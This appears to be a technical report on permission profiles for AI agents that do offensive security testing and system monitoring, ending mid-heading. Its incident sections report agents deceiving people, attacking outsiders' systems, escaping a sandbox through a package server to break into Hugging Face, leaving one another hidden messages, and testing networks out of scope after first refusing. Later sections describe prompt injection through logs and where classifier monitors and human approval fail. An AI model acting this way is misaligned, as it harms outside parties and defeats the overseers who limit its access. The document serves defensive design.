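- The agents were persistent. Nobody told them to deceive people, but deception was one of the routes they found while looking for a solution.
- The task was hard, and errors in the setup sometimes made it harder. In a number of runs, the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, however.
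- AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.
- Nothing was watching the evaluation as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.
- AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the open internet against outsiders, or to avoid manipulating people. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

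Adding the missing instruction would be easy, but it probably wouldn't be enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) re-created the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently carried out attacks that it said would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. Other providers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

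The agents in the office-policy experiment lacked the facts they needed, but Mythos 5 attacked even though it could often produce the relevant fact when asked. AISI (2026) concludes in its account of the follow-up work that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What AISI changed, and Australia's guidance

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI made the three changes it had promised and was able to resume most evaluation work by 1 October. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

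The most important change for the profile is to internet access. AISI planned to build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already did in all its other evaluations, and to require a positive reason for any internet access. The plan in effect changed internet access from default-allow to default-deny.

AISI also introduced monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the scope. It now wants evaluations to be designed on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, with limits set in advance on how far it could get. Its plan includes extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks matter for permissions because an agent with no legitimate way to succeed has more reason to test every limit in its profile.

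On 12 November the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published similar advice. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is for organisations that test agents with access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or that weaken a model's safeguards to see what it can do. ASD advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and to use limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

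ASD tells organisations to have emergency shutdown procedures and to test them. Without testing, operators may discover during an incident that the shutdown switch ends the agent's current session but leaves its other processes running, or that the only person who can use it is unavailable. The guidance excludes production environments, so it doesn't strictly apply to a company that sends an agent against its own live network. The same precautions seem at least as necessary there, since people depend on the systems being targeted.

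### When the barrier fails

A profile can deny outbound network access and still fail if the agent gets around the restriction. This happened at OpenAI in the same month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they could get software from an internal server that supplied copies of public packages. Agents found flaws in that server, reached the internet through it, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely to look for answers to the exercises.

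AISI's agents had used internet access that their profile gave them, and anyone who read the rules could have seen that this access was open. OpenAI's agents used a route that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI's rules would have looked sound, but the package server had its own connection to the internet, so any agent that could control the server effectively had internet access too.

Part of the problem was that the agents had more access than they needed. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads shared one credential for the package server. The agents needed it to fetch software, but it evidently also let them write to the server, and agents on separate tasks used it to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI later removed the shared credential from new research workloads. AISI had a similar problem when later agents picked up accounts and other material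 that an earlier one had left in public. An operator who wants runs to be independent has to make sure that agents in different runs can't write to a shared location.

OpenAI also had chances to stop earlier. A team noticed some disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The package server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline the next day, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not discover the wider intrusion until 19 July.

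A stop switch therefore needs a rule about when to use it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, so responders don't have to find each run individually.

OpenAI is restricting outgoing network connections to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another system, and get only a service that supplies cached pages. Separate network controls surround them at the sandbox and in the wider computing cluster, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own boundaries. OpenAI aims to prevent a single flaw from being enough to open a path out.

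After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from its products cut the rate to less than 1% of the original. The experiments changed both together, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from the prompt. The reduction is valuable, but a developer that runs thousands of tests can still expect some failures.

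The tasks themselves contributed, as they had at AISI. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task seems broken or impossible. A harness could support this by giving the agent a tool to report that a task has no solution within the scope, so that giving up is a permitted action.

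A barrier can also be missing because of a simple mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during evaluations built by one partner. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and missed the fourth at first because the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. An operator can catch this error before a run by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's environment, which should fail.

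### How agents drift out of scope

The agents in these incidents worked without a person directing each step. Yu and colleagues tested whether a human tester at the keyboard would keep an agent in bounds. They recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with Claude Code running the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours, a copy of the same network and the same authorised scope. The researchers also let the agent attempt the task once by itself.

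They counted each operation against an unauthorised machine, or each scan of an unauthorised part of the network, as one out-of-scope attempt:

| | 20 people with a model | 20 people without | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Runs with findings on internal machines | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Runs that went out of scope | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Out-of-scope attempts in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

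The model made people much better at testing but also much more likely to go out of scope. Four participants account for 87% of the 505 attempts, so the total overstates what a typical participant did. But when the researchers excluded those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 people with a model still went out of scope, compared with 2 of the 16 without one.

Some increase in out-of-scope attempts is to be expected, because people with a model did more and got further into the network, where there were more ways to go out of scope. That can't fully explain the increase, because the agent working alone made 73 such attempts without gaining a foothold on any internal machine.

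In one transcript, a participant asked the model to check the connection to two authorised parts of the network. The model found another part that was out of scope and tested it without asking. In a different session, the model refused to test unauthorised networks, then tested them later in the same run. A practitioner in the researchers' survey of 167 people suggested that this drift may happen because the software compresses the earlier conversation as a session grows, and the limits may get lost.

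Human approval sometimes contributed to scope violations. In one session, the model suggested several directions, including a network outside the scope, and the participant picked that one. The model treated the choice as authorisation, and when it later identified the network as missing from the original list, it continued, citing the participant's approval. In another session, the participant forbade the out-of-scope targets that the model proposed, and the model left them alone. A person can keep an agent in scope, but only by noticing the problem each time, and one broad instruction may trigger tool calls against many machines.

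The survey results are consistent with this. Of the 60 respondents who usually give the model a goal and let it plan the work, 43% listed the model straying from the scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems. In the groups that delegated less, 6% to 26% did.

The experiment used one network, one model and one harness, and other combinations could do better or worse, but its practical lesson doesn't depend on the exact rate. Yu and colleagues recommend that the system check tool calls against the list of authorised targets and restrict network access through gateways. The tester shouldn't be able to add a target, because only its owner can agree to that. The harness should therefore refuse an out-of-scope connection even if the tester approves it, as NeuroSploit's token is designed to ensure.

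### Do closed networks make tests less realistic?

Real attackers use the internet to look up known weaknesses, download tools and read the target's documentation. A test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do, and the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. AISI opened the network for this reason.

It applies mainly to tests of a model's abilities. A company that tests its own network wants to find its own weaknesses, and it would learn little about them from an agent's contact with strangers' systems. If the company also wants to know whether staff would fall for a fraudulent email, the profile can list the recipients and the agent can write only to them.

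Open network access makes a test more like a real attack, but it can also make the score harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents searched online for answers to the exercises, and a model that finds a published solution may score well without having the skill being tested.

Local copies of tools and software packages remove the most common reason for opening network access. OpenAI used such a system, and its package server became the way past the barrier, so the server needs as much protection as the barrier. A server that staff fill in advance and then disconnect is safer than one that fetches packages on request, but an agent that needs something unexpected has to wait for a person to add it.

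A simulated internet goes further. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, the models found new routes to the internet, so an offline environment still needs repeated testing. An agent that expects everything around it to be artificial may also be less careful if a mistake connects it to the real internet. Mythos 5 was already quick to decide that real people were simulated.

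Some tests will still need live access, which both organisations now treat as an exception that somebody has to justify. The exception should specify what the agent may do at an address, as well as which address it may contact. For example, GitHub might well be on a list of approved domains because it is an obvious source of security tools, but AISI's agent submitted its malicious code there, and a rule permitting the whole domain would have allowed that. Staff can avoid the problem by downloading the tools themselves and giving the agent copies.

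## What should a monitoring agent be allowed to do?

A monitoring agent works on systems that people are using. For example, when an online shop's checkout slows down, an alert starts the agent. It searches the logs, compares metrics (regular measurements such as memory use), looks at recent code changes, and explains the likely fault to an engineer. It can do all of this without changing the checkout.

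A monitoring agent needs to read widely, because a fault often starts far from where people notice it. Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, had trouble with a connection to a partner's system. AWS reports that its operations agent ruled out the login system, examined recent deployments and traced the problem to a new version of the code that couldn't handle one value in a database. An agent permitted to read only data about the failing connection would have missed the cause. At the bank Capital One, a single customer login involves hundreds of components that belong to many teams, so nobody could list in advance the ones relevant to a fault.

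### The few permitted changes

The profile is mostly read-only, but the agent needs some write access to report its diagnoses. It usually needs to open tickets, comment on existing ones, and page engineers, which sets off an alert on their phones. For a long time AWS's agent could do little more than this. According to an older version of AWS's security documentation, the agent's tools could open tickets and support cases but could not change any other resource.

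Even these small writes can cause trouble. An engineer who gets forty pages in a night will start to ignore them. Anything the agent writes in a comment on a public project becomes public. A ticket can also trigger more automated work. AWS, for example, lets customers start an investigation from a ticket, so one agent's careless wording could mislead another. The profile should therefore specify who receives the agent's messages and how many it may send.

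The agent should also be able to add to a ticket but not edit or delete what other people wrote. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system for agents with a separate "Append" permission, which lets an agent add to a file but not overwrite it.

### How GitHub separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents on a code repository, gives an agent read-only permissions by default. Suppose a team wants an agent to explain each failed build. The settings in GitHub's own example would be enough:

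```
permissions:
  contents: read
  actions: read
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
  add-comment:
```

The first part lets the agent read the code and the records of automated builds. The second part lists the changes the workflow may make, which GitHub calls safe outputs. This workflow may create an issue (GitHub's name for a ticket) and add a comment.

The agent reads the build log and works out what went wrong, but it can't create an issue itself. It puts the text of the issue in a request, and a separate job cleans up the content and creates the issue. If the agent tries to change the code, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection, its own permissions don't allow it, and the separate job's list of operations doesn't include code changes.

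GitHub says the split leaves an audit trail, limits the damage from a misbehaving agent, provides a place for an approval step and defends against prompt injection. However, it adds one job to each run.

The separate job can restrict the kind of write, but it can't check whether the diagnosis is right. It may also miss a customer's details in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Anyone can read an issue in a public repository, so a team that handles private data should send the agent's findings somewhere else.

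The `id-token: write` permission bypasses safe outputs. It doesn't allow changes to the repository, but it lets the workflow request a short-lived token for logging in to a cloud provider. The provider's settings determine what the agent can do there, so an agent that is read-only on GitHub might be able to change the company's servers. GitHub's software prints a reminder to check those settings.

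### Why reading is not harmless

Reading is much safer than writing, but it can still expose secrets, mislead the agent or slow down a live system. *The Read-Only Ratchet*, a tianpan.co blog post about giving agents permissions gradually, is too optimistic in saying that a read-only agent that goes wrong does zero damage.

Besides stray passwords, logs can contain customers' personal data. AWS warns that its agent does not filter personal data out of its summaries, and tells customers to remove such data before they store their logs. Keeping logs clean takes constant attention. In October 2026, AWS's *What's new* added a warning that CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, can record unexpected fields in a request to the agent exactly as the sender wrote them, so a password in the wrong field would end up in the log.

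Read access also tends to spread beyond logs. *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (Takayama, 2026) traces the agent's standard policy through nine versions in a little over three months. The last two updates removed nothing and added permissions for several services. Customers could also choose to let the agent read database records and stored files, and decrypt data. In August AWS extended these options to every action in its general read-only policy. If a customer turned them all on, the "read-only" agent could read much of what the company stores. A log watcher should start with access to logs and get access to databases only if its investigations often need it.

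A public web server logs the requests it receives, so a visitor without an account can put text in front of the monitoring agent. AWS lists logs and resource tags (labels that staff attach to servers and other resources) among the places where a prompt injection could appear, and makes customers responsible for connecting only trusted data. That is hardly possible for the logs of a public website. Microsoft makes the safer assumption that its own operations agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because of a "poisoned log line" or through its own mistake.

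Queries also use resources. Takayama asked AWS's agent to count the events in a table of logs. The query ran for about 68 seconds and scanned 6.25 GB, then failed because the agent wasn't allowed to save the results. AWS points out that customers pay for the log queries the agent runs. A large search of an archive may only waste money, but the same search on a live database could slow down the service during the incident the agent is investigating. The profile can limit the time range, the running time and the number of queries, and direct heavy searches to a copy of the database.

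The failed query also shows that reading and writing are hard to separate completely. Takayama had given the agent full administrator permissions for the test, so AWS's own limits on the agent presumably blocked a harmless write that the task needed. Letting the agent write query results to one folder, and nowhere else, would fix this at little risk.

### Closing connections after a sensitive read

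Reading turns into a leak when the agent also has a way to send data out, which is the last part of the lethal trifecta. A fixed profile can prevent this by forbidding the agent to read sensitive files or by giving it no outgoing connections. Lu and colleagues consider both too restrictive, because the agent may never open a sensitive file during a particular task. Their rule waits until it does:

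Read ∈ *P*(*f*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ *P*(*s*, Agent))

Here *f* is a sensitive file, *s* is an outgoing network connection and *P* is the set of operations the agent may perform on each. The symbol □ means "at every later moment" and ¬ means "not". If the agent reads the file at time *t*, it can never send anything through the connection after that. ClawLess enforces its rules by intercepting system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system for access to files or the network. Scripts the agent downloads run in a sandbox whose permissions can't exceed the agent's own.

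This restriction severely limits a monitoring agent. If the agent opens a sensitive log in the first minute and finds the fault in the tenth, it can no longer page anyone or send a ticket to an outside service. It also can't query a log store over the network, because a query is an outgoing message. If the agent's program contacts its model over the internet, the agent stops working unless the operator makes an exception for that connection.

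The rule also relies on somebody having marked the right files as sensitive. It would miss a password in an ordinary log. If an operator marks every log as sensitive to prevent this, the rule amounts to a fixed ban on outgoing connections, because a log watcher opens a log almost immediately. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't clear how often the rule would leave an agent cut off in practice.

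A workable compromise is to close all of the agent's connections except one to a separate reporting step, similar to GitHub's. After the agent reads sensitive data, that step could accept only a short form giving the service's name, the severity and the location of the relevant log entry. An engineer with the right access can then open the entry. The form makes leaks much harder, but it also stops the agent from explaining the fault in its own words.

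ClawLess has a simpler way to protect passwords and access keys that the agent needs for its own work. With a permission called "Visible", the agent can refer to a credential and use it to log in to a service, but can't read its contents. The credential never enters the agent's context, so the agent can't repeat it in a ticket.

### How operations agents separate diagnosis from repair

Microsoft and AWS sell agents that investigate faults and can repair some of them. One is Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent has two separate controls. Permissions determine which resources it can read or change, and the run mode determines whether it needs approval before acting.

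A new agent has read-only access, according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*. To let it make changes, an administrator gives it a role with more permissions, which can cover one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, an agent in Review mode investigates, proposes a command, such as restarting an application, and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it runs the command at once and reports what it did.

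The agent's overall default is Review mode, but this applies only where a response plan or scheduled task has no mode of its own, and new plans and tasks default to Autonomous. A company that gives the agent a wider role and leaves the other settings alone could therefore have an agent that repairs live systems without asking for approval. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production.

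Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, without approval unless the company adds its own check. Outgoing network access is also unrestricted by default. Microsoft's *Network integration* recommends this setting only for short-term development or testing with no sensitive data, and advises using a virtual network in production. A monitoring agent reads sensitive data, so its owner should change the network setting before connecting any logs.

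*Execute Mitigations* also mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that never take action, but *Run modes* doesn't list one. Limiting the agent to read permissions is more dependable, although an administrator can still temporarily give it wider access for a particular command. Whatever its role, the agent won't delete resources or run any command on Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys.

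Companies can also write finer rules. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* lists separate tools for reading and writing, so a rule can block `RunAzCliWriteCommands` and leave `RunAzCliReadCommands` available. The list also includes a general terminal and a tool that runs Python programs, so blocking only the tools with "write" in their names may not stop every change. An administrator's custom check can override a deny rule, even one that applies everywhere, so an auditor has to read both the checks and the rules.

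AWS added repairs later and requires more setup for them. Since 25 August 2026, its agent has been able to carry out "directed actions", AWS's term for operations that a person explicitly requests. Read-only actions are available by default, but those that create or modify resources are off. To turn these on, an administrator registers a second role, separate from the one for investigations, and enables the feature.

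*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes the checks on each change. An operator has to approve the change first. If the operation is on a list that AWS maintains, AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. The agent refuses some operations, such as deleting resources or changing the boundaries that limit its own permissions, even if the role allows them and the operator approves.

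AWS's ready-made policy for the second role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every operation outside nine excluded services, which mostly manage identities and accounts. In one of Takayama's tests, the role allowed the agent to restore a missing firewall rule, but the agent couldn't do so because the operation wasn't on AWS's list. In another, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered. For now, the list limits what the agent can do with this role, but AWS can extend the list at any time, and the role would already permit most additions. A company can avoid this by writing a role that allows only the repairs it wants.

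AWS has renamed the product AWS Ops Agent and continued to expand the feature. In November, it expanded directed actions for outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty, according to its *Document history*. Since 2 December, its guidance has also covered running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back changes.

### When should a monitoring agent also repair?

The main argument for letting the agent make repairs is speed. In an example from Microsoft, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. because an application has used 94% of its memory. The agent finds that a restart fixed the same problem before and proposes another. In Review mode, the application keeps running out of memory until somebody wakes up and approves the restart. Microsoft argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, people are still operating the system one click at a time. It keeps human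 review for irreversible actions with serious consequences and wants to make many others safe enough to run automatically.

Published figures on speed suggest that a company can get much of the benefit of a monitoring agent from one that only reads and reports. AWS reports that customers and partners who used the preview of its agent cut the time needed to resolve incidents by up to 75%. The agent could not yet change anything, so people made the repairs. The agent also found the cause of one disruption at Western Governors University, another AWS customer, which resolved it in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. These figures come from the vendor and probably show its better results, and they provide little evidence about automatic repair.

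A wrong diagnosis does more harm when the agent can act on it. The same symptom may call for a restart in one case and more capacity in another, and an unnecessary restart interrupts a working service and may erase evidence of the real fault. Misleading text in the logs also becomes more dangerous, because an agent that can make repairs might act on it before anybody reads it, rather than just send an engineer a misleading ticket.

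Human approval helps, but a person may still approve an unsafe repair. In a demonstration published by Microsoft, the agent offered three ways to reconnect an application to its database. The fastest opened the database server to public network access, and the agent's summary listed it as suited to quick repairs outside production. A slower option admitted only the application's addresses. The person running the demonstration approved the fastest. This was a demonstration, but a tired engineer might well do the same during a real outage. The profile can rule out repairs that weaken security, so that the agent never offers them.

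Automatic repair is best suited to familiar faults where the action affects a single service and the agent can measure whether it worked. Restarting one of ten identical web servers is a good example, unlike changing who has access to a system or opening a firewall. The profile should also limit how often the agent repeats a repair. If memory fills up again an hour after a restart, the agent should page an engineer rather than keep restarting the server.

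Companies can extend the list of automatic repairs gradually. Microsoft advises them to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous only for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve its proposals. tianpan.co suggests that an approval rate above 90% is evidence that the agent understands its task, and recommends removing permissions after an anomaly. But approval rates can mislead, since opening the database to the public network would have counted as an approval. It is better to record whether each repair worked and whether anyone later had to undo it.

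Repair also works best as a separate profile. The monitoring agent can send a request that names one service and one action from a fixed list, and a separate step with its own credential can check the request and carry it out. The monitoring agent, which reads text written by strangers, then never holds a credential that can change production. A prompt injection might still cause an unneeded restart, but it couldn't make the agent delete a database.

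### The two profiles side by side

The monitoring profile below leaves repairs to that separate step. The offensive-security profile is for a test of a company's own network.

| | Offensive security | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only the systems whose owner agreed to the test | Any system that might help explain a fault |
| Reading | Anything on the targets, but no private company data elsewhere | Logs, metrics, alerts and recent changes, with secrets removed and limits on query size |
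| Writing | Almost anything on the targets, apart from agreed exclusions | New tickets, comments and pages to fixed recipients |
| Running code | Any command or testing tool on the targets | Searches, and analysis in a sandbox that can only read company systems |
| Egress | The targets only | Log stores, plus the ticketing and paging services |
| Credentials | Separate for each run, expiring when the test ends | Read-only, and usable by the agent without being visible to it |
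| Human approval | For the few actions that could interrupt business; only the owner can add a target | None for routine reads and reports; required for repairs outside a short, tested list |

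## When should an action be allowed, denied or put to a person?

The offensive-security and monitoring profiles each allow some actions, deny others and send a few to a person for a decision. Whoever writes a profile has to make this choice for every kind of action, weighing the risks of granting too little or too much permission against the time it takes to ask a person.

### A simple cost model

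A small model helps to compare the three options. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. For one kind of request:

- *p* is the chance that the task needs the action, and *D* is the cost of going without it.
- *q* is the chance that the request is a misuse, through the agent's own mistake or a prompt injection, and *L* is the resulting loss.
- *k* is the cost of one prompt, mostly the reviewer's time.
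- *r* is the share of misuses that the reviewer refuses.

The expected costs are then:

Deny: *p*·*D*

Allow: *q*·*L*

Ask: *k* + (1 − *r*)·*q*·*L*

The profile should use whichever option costs least. With a prompt that costs 1 and a careful reviewer who refuses 90% of misuses, three common actions come out differently:

| Action | *p* | *D* | *q* | *L* | Deny | Allow | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
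| Read a log | 0.95 | 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1.01 | Allow |
| Delete a production table | 0.02 | 30 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.6 | 100 | 11 | Deny |
| Restart a service | 0.4 | 60 | 0.002 | 20,000 | 24 | 40 | 5 | Ask |

For the log, the burden of the prompt alone is ten times the expected loss from allowing the read. Denying the table deletion is better than asking even a perfect reviewer, because the agent needs the deletion so rarely that the expected loss from denying it is smaller than the burden of one prompt.

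The restart is the only case where the best choice depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer refuses just 30% of misuses, asking costs 1 + 0.7 × 40 = 29, and denying has the lowest cost, at 24. Asking and denying cost the same when the reviewer refuses about 43% of misuses. Below that rate, the company would do better to remove the ask rule and deny restarts.

Nobody knows *q* or *L* precisely, but the clearer answers hold even if the estimates are far off. For the log, asking would become the best option only if the chance of misuse were about 11 times higher. For the table, allowing would become the best option only if that chance were more than 160 times lower.

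The model leaves out a lot. A reviewer may refuse an action that the task needed. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, so denying an action doesn't always prevent the loss. The chance of misuse also changes during a session, and rises once the agent has read a stranger's web page. The model evaluates each request separately, although two harmless actions can be dangerous together. It also uses averages, but a company that couldn't survive losing its database should give that loss more weight than its average cost.

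The most important omission is that *r* isn't fixed, because people may pay less attention as prompts accumulate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of policies changed with the assumed strength of this effect. The paper concludes that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

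### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop examining them, which is called approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August, and that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them.

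A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most requests are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The comparison with plans may point to it, but people reject plans for many reasons, including taste.

An experiment in the August article provides more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

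If reviewers in the restart example refused 13.6% of misuses, asking would lead to a loss of about 36, much more than denying would. If they refused 5%, the loss would be 39, so the prompt would barely reduce the loss from allowing every restart. Testers working on somebody else's code may well be less careful than engineers protecting their own systems, but even the early rate of 13.6% is far below the 43% needed to justify the prompt.

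Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used `bypassPermissions` or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, counts user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

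The same study found 31 reports in which the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains, and even an attentive reviewer can't tell what that is from the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

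For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed, and let the user say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A harness that offers to stop asking after the tenth approval may turn a tired user's habit into a standing allow rule.

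But reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one at a time. Another first set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

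The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the result suggests a separate problem, which is that people choose "ask" because it feels cautious and then approve the action when it comes up. People who already know that an action is unacceptable when they write a rule should choose "deny".

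### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely control. Claude Code's auto mode is one such reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. Anthropic later extended the default to interactive sessions on all plans, though organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

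Anthropic's current documentation sets out the order in which auto mode handles a tool call, with some exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It suspends allow rules that would permit almost any program, such as one covering every Python command.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder, other than protected files such as its own settings.
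3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

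The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Therefore neither persuasive reasoning from the agent nor hostile text on a web page can influence the decision. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job by number, it may have looked the number up or made it up.

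In the version that Anthropic described in March, a fast filter first gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. The model then reasoned at greater length about anything the filter had flagged. Anthropic measured both stages:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
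| Attempts to send data out missed, among 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents about nine actions, so a few different results would change it noticeably. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't permit it to overwrite the project's shared history. In one of Yu and colleagues' sessions, the model misread a tester's approval in a similar way.

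Even with these misses, the classifier would be a useful reviewer in the restart example. It would catch 83% of misuses, and asking it would cost about 8, assuming a check costs as much as a human prompt. False alarms at the measured rate would add only about 0.1. The false-alarm rate for restarts is probably higher, because a restart looks more like a dangerous action than most tool calls do.

The August article reports several further tests:

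- In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and missed 6 that a tester had refused.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.
- Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.
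- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

The tester experiment is the strongest evidence that the classifier catches more than a distracted person does. The injection results are weaker evidence for the classifier. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even in `bypassPermissions` mode, so most of the resistance must have come from the models. The comparison of flagged sessions is also weak evidence, since users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

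OpenAI's similar feature for Codex reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour.

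OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so turning it on does not widen the permission profile. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises customers to adjust the sandbox first, for example by making one scratch folder writable. This reserves review for unusual actions, and would help a human reviewer too.

### Why a classifier is not a security boundary

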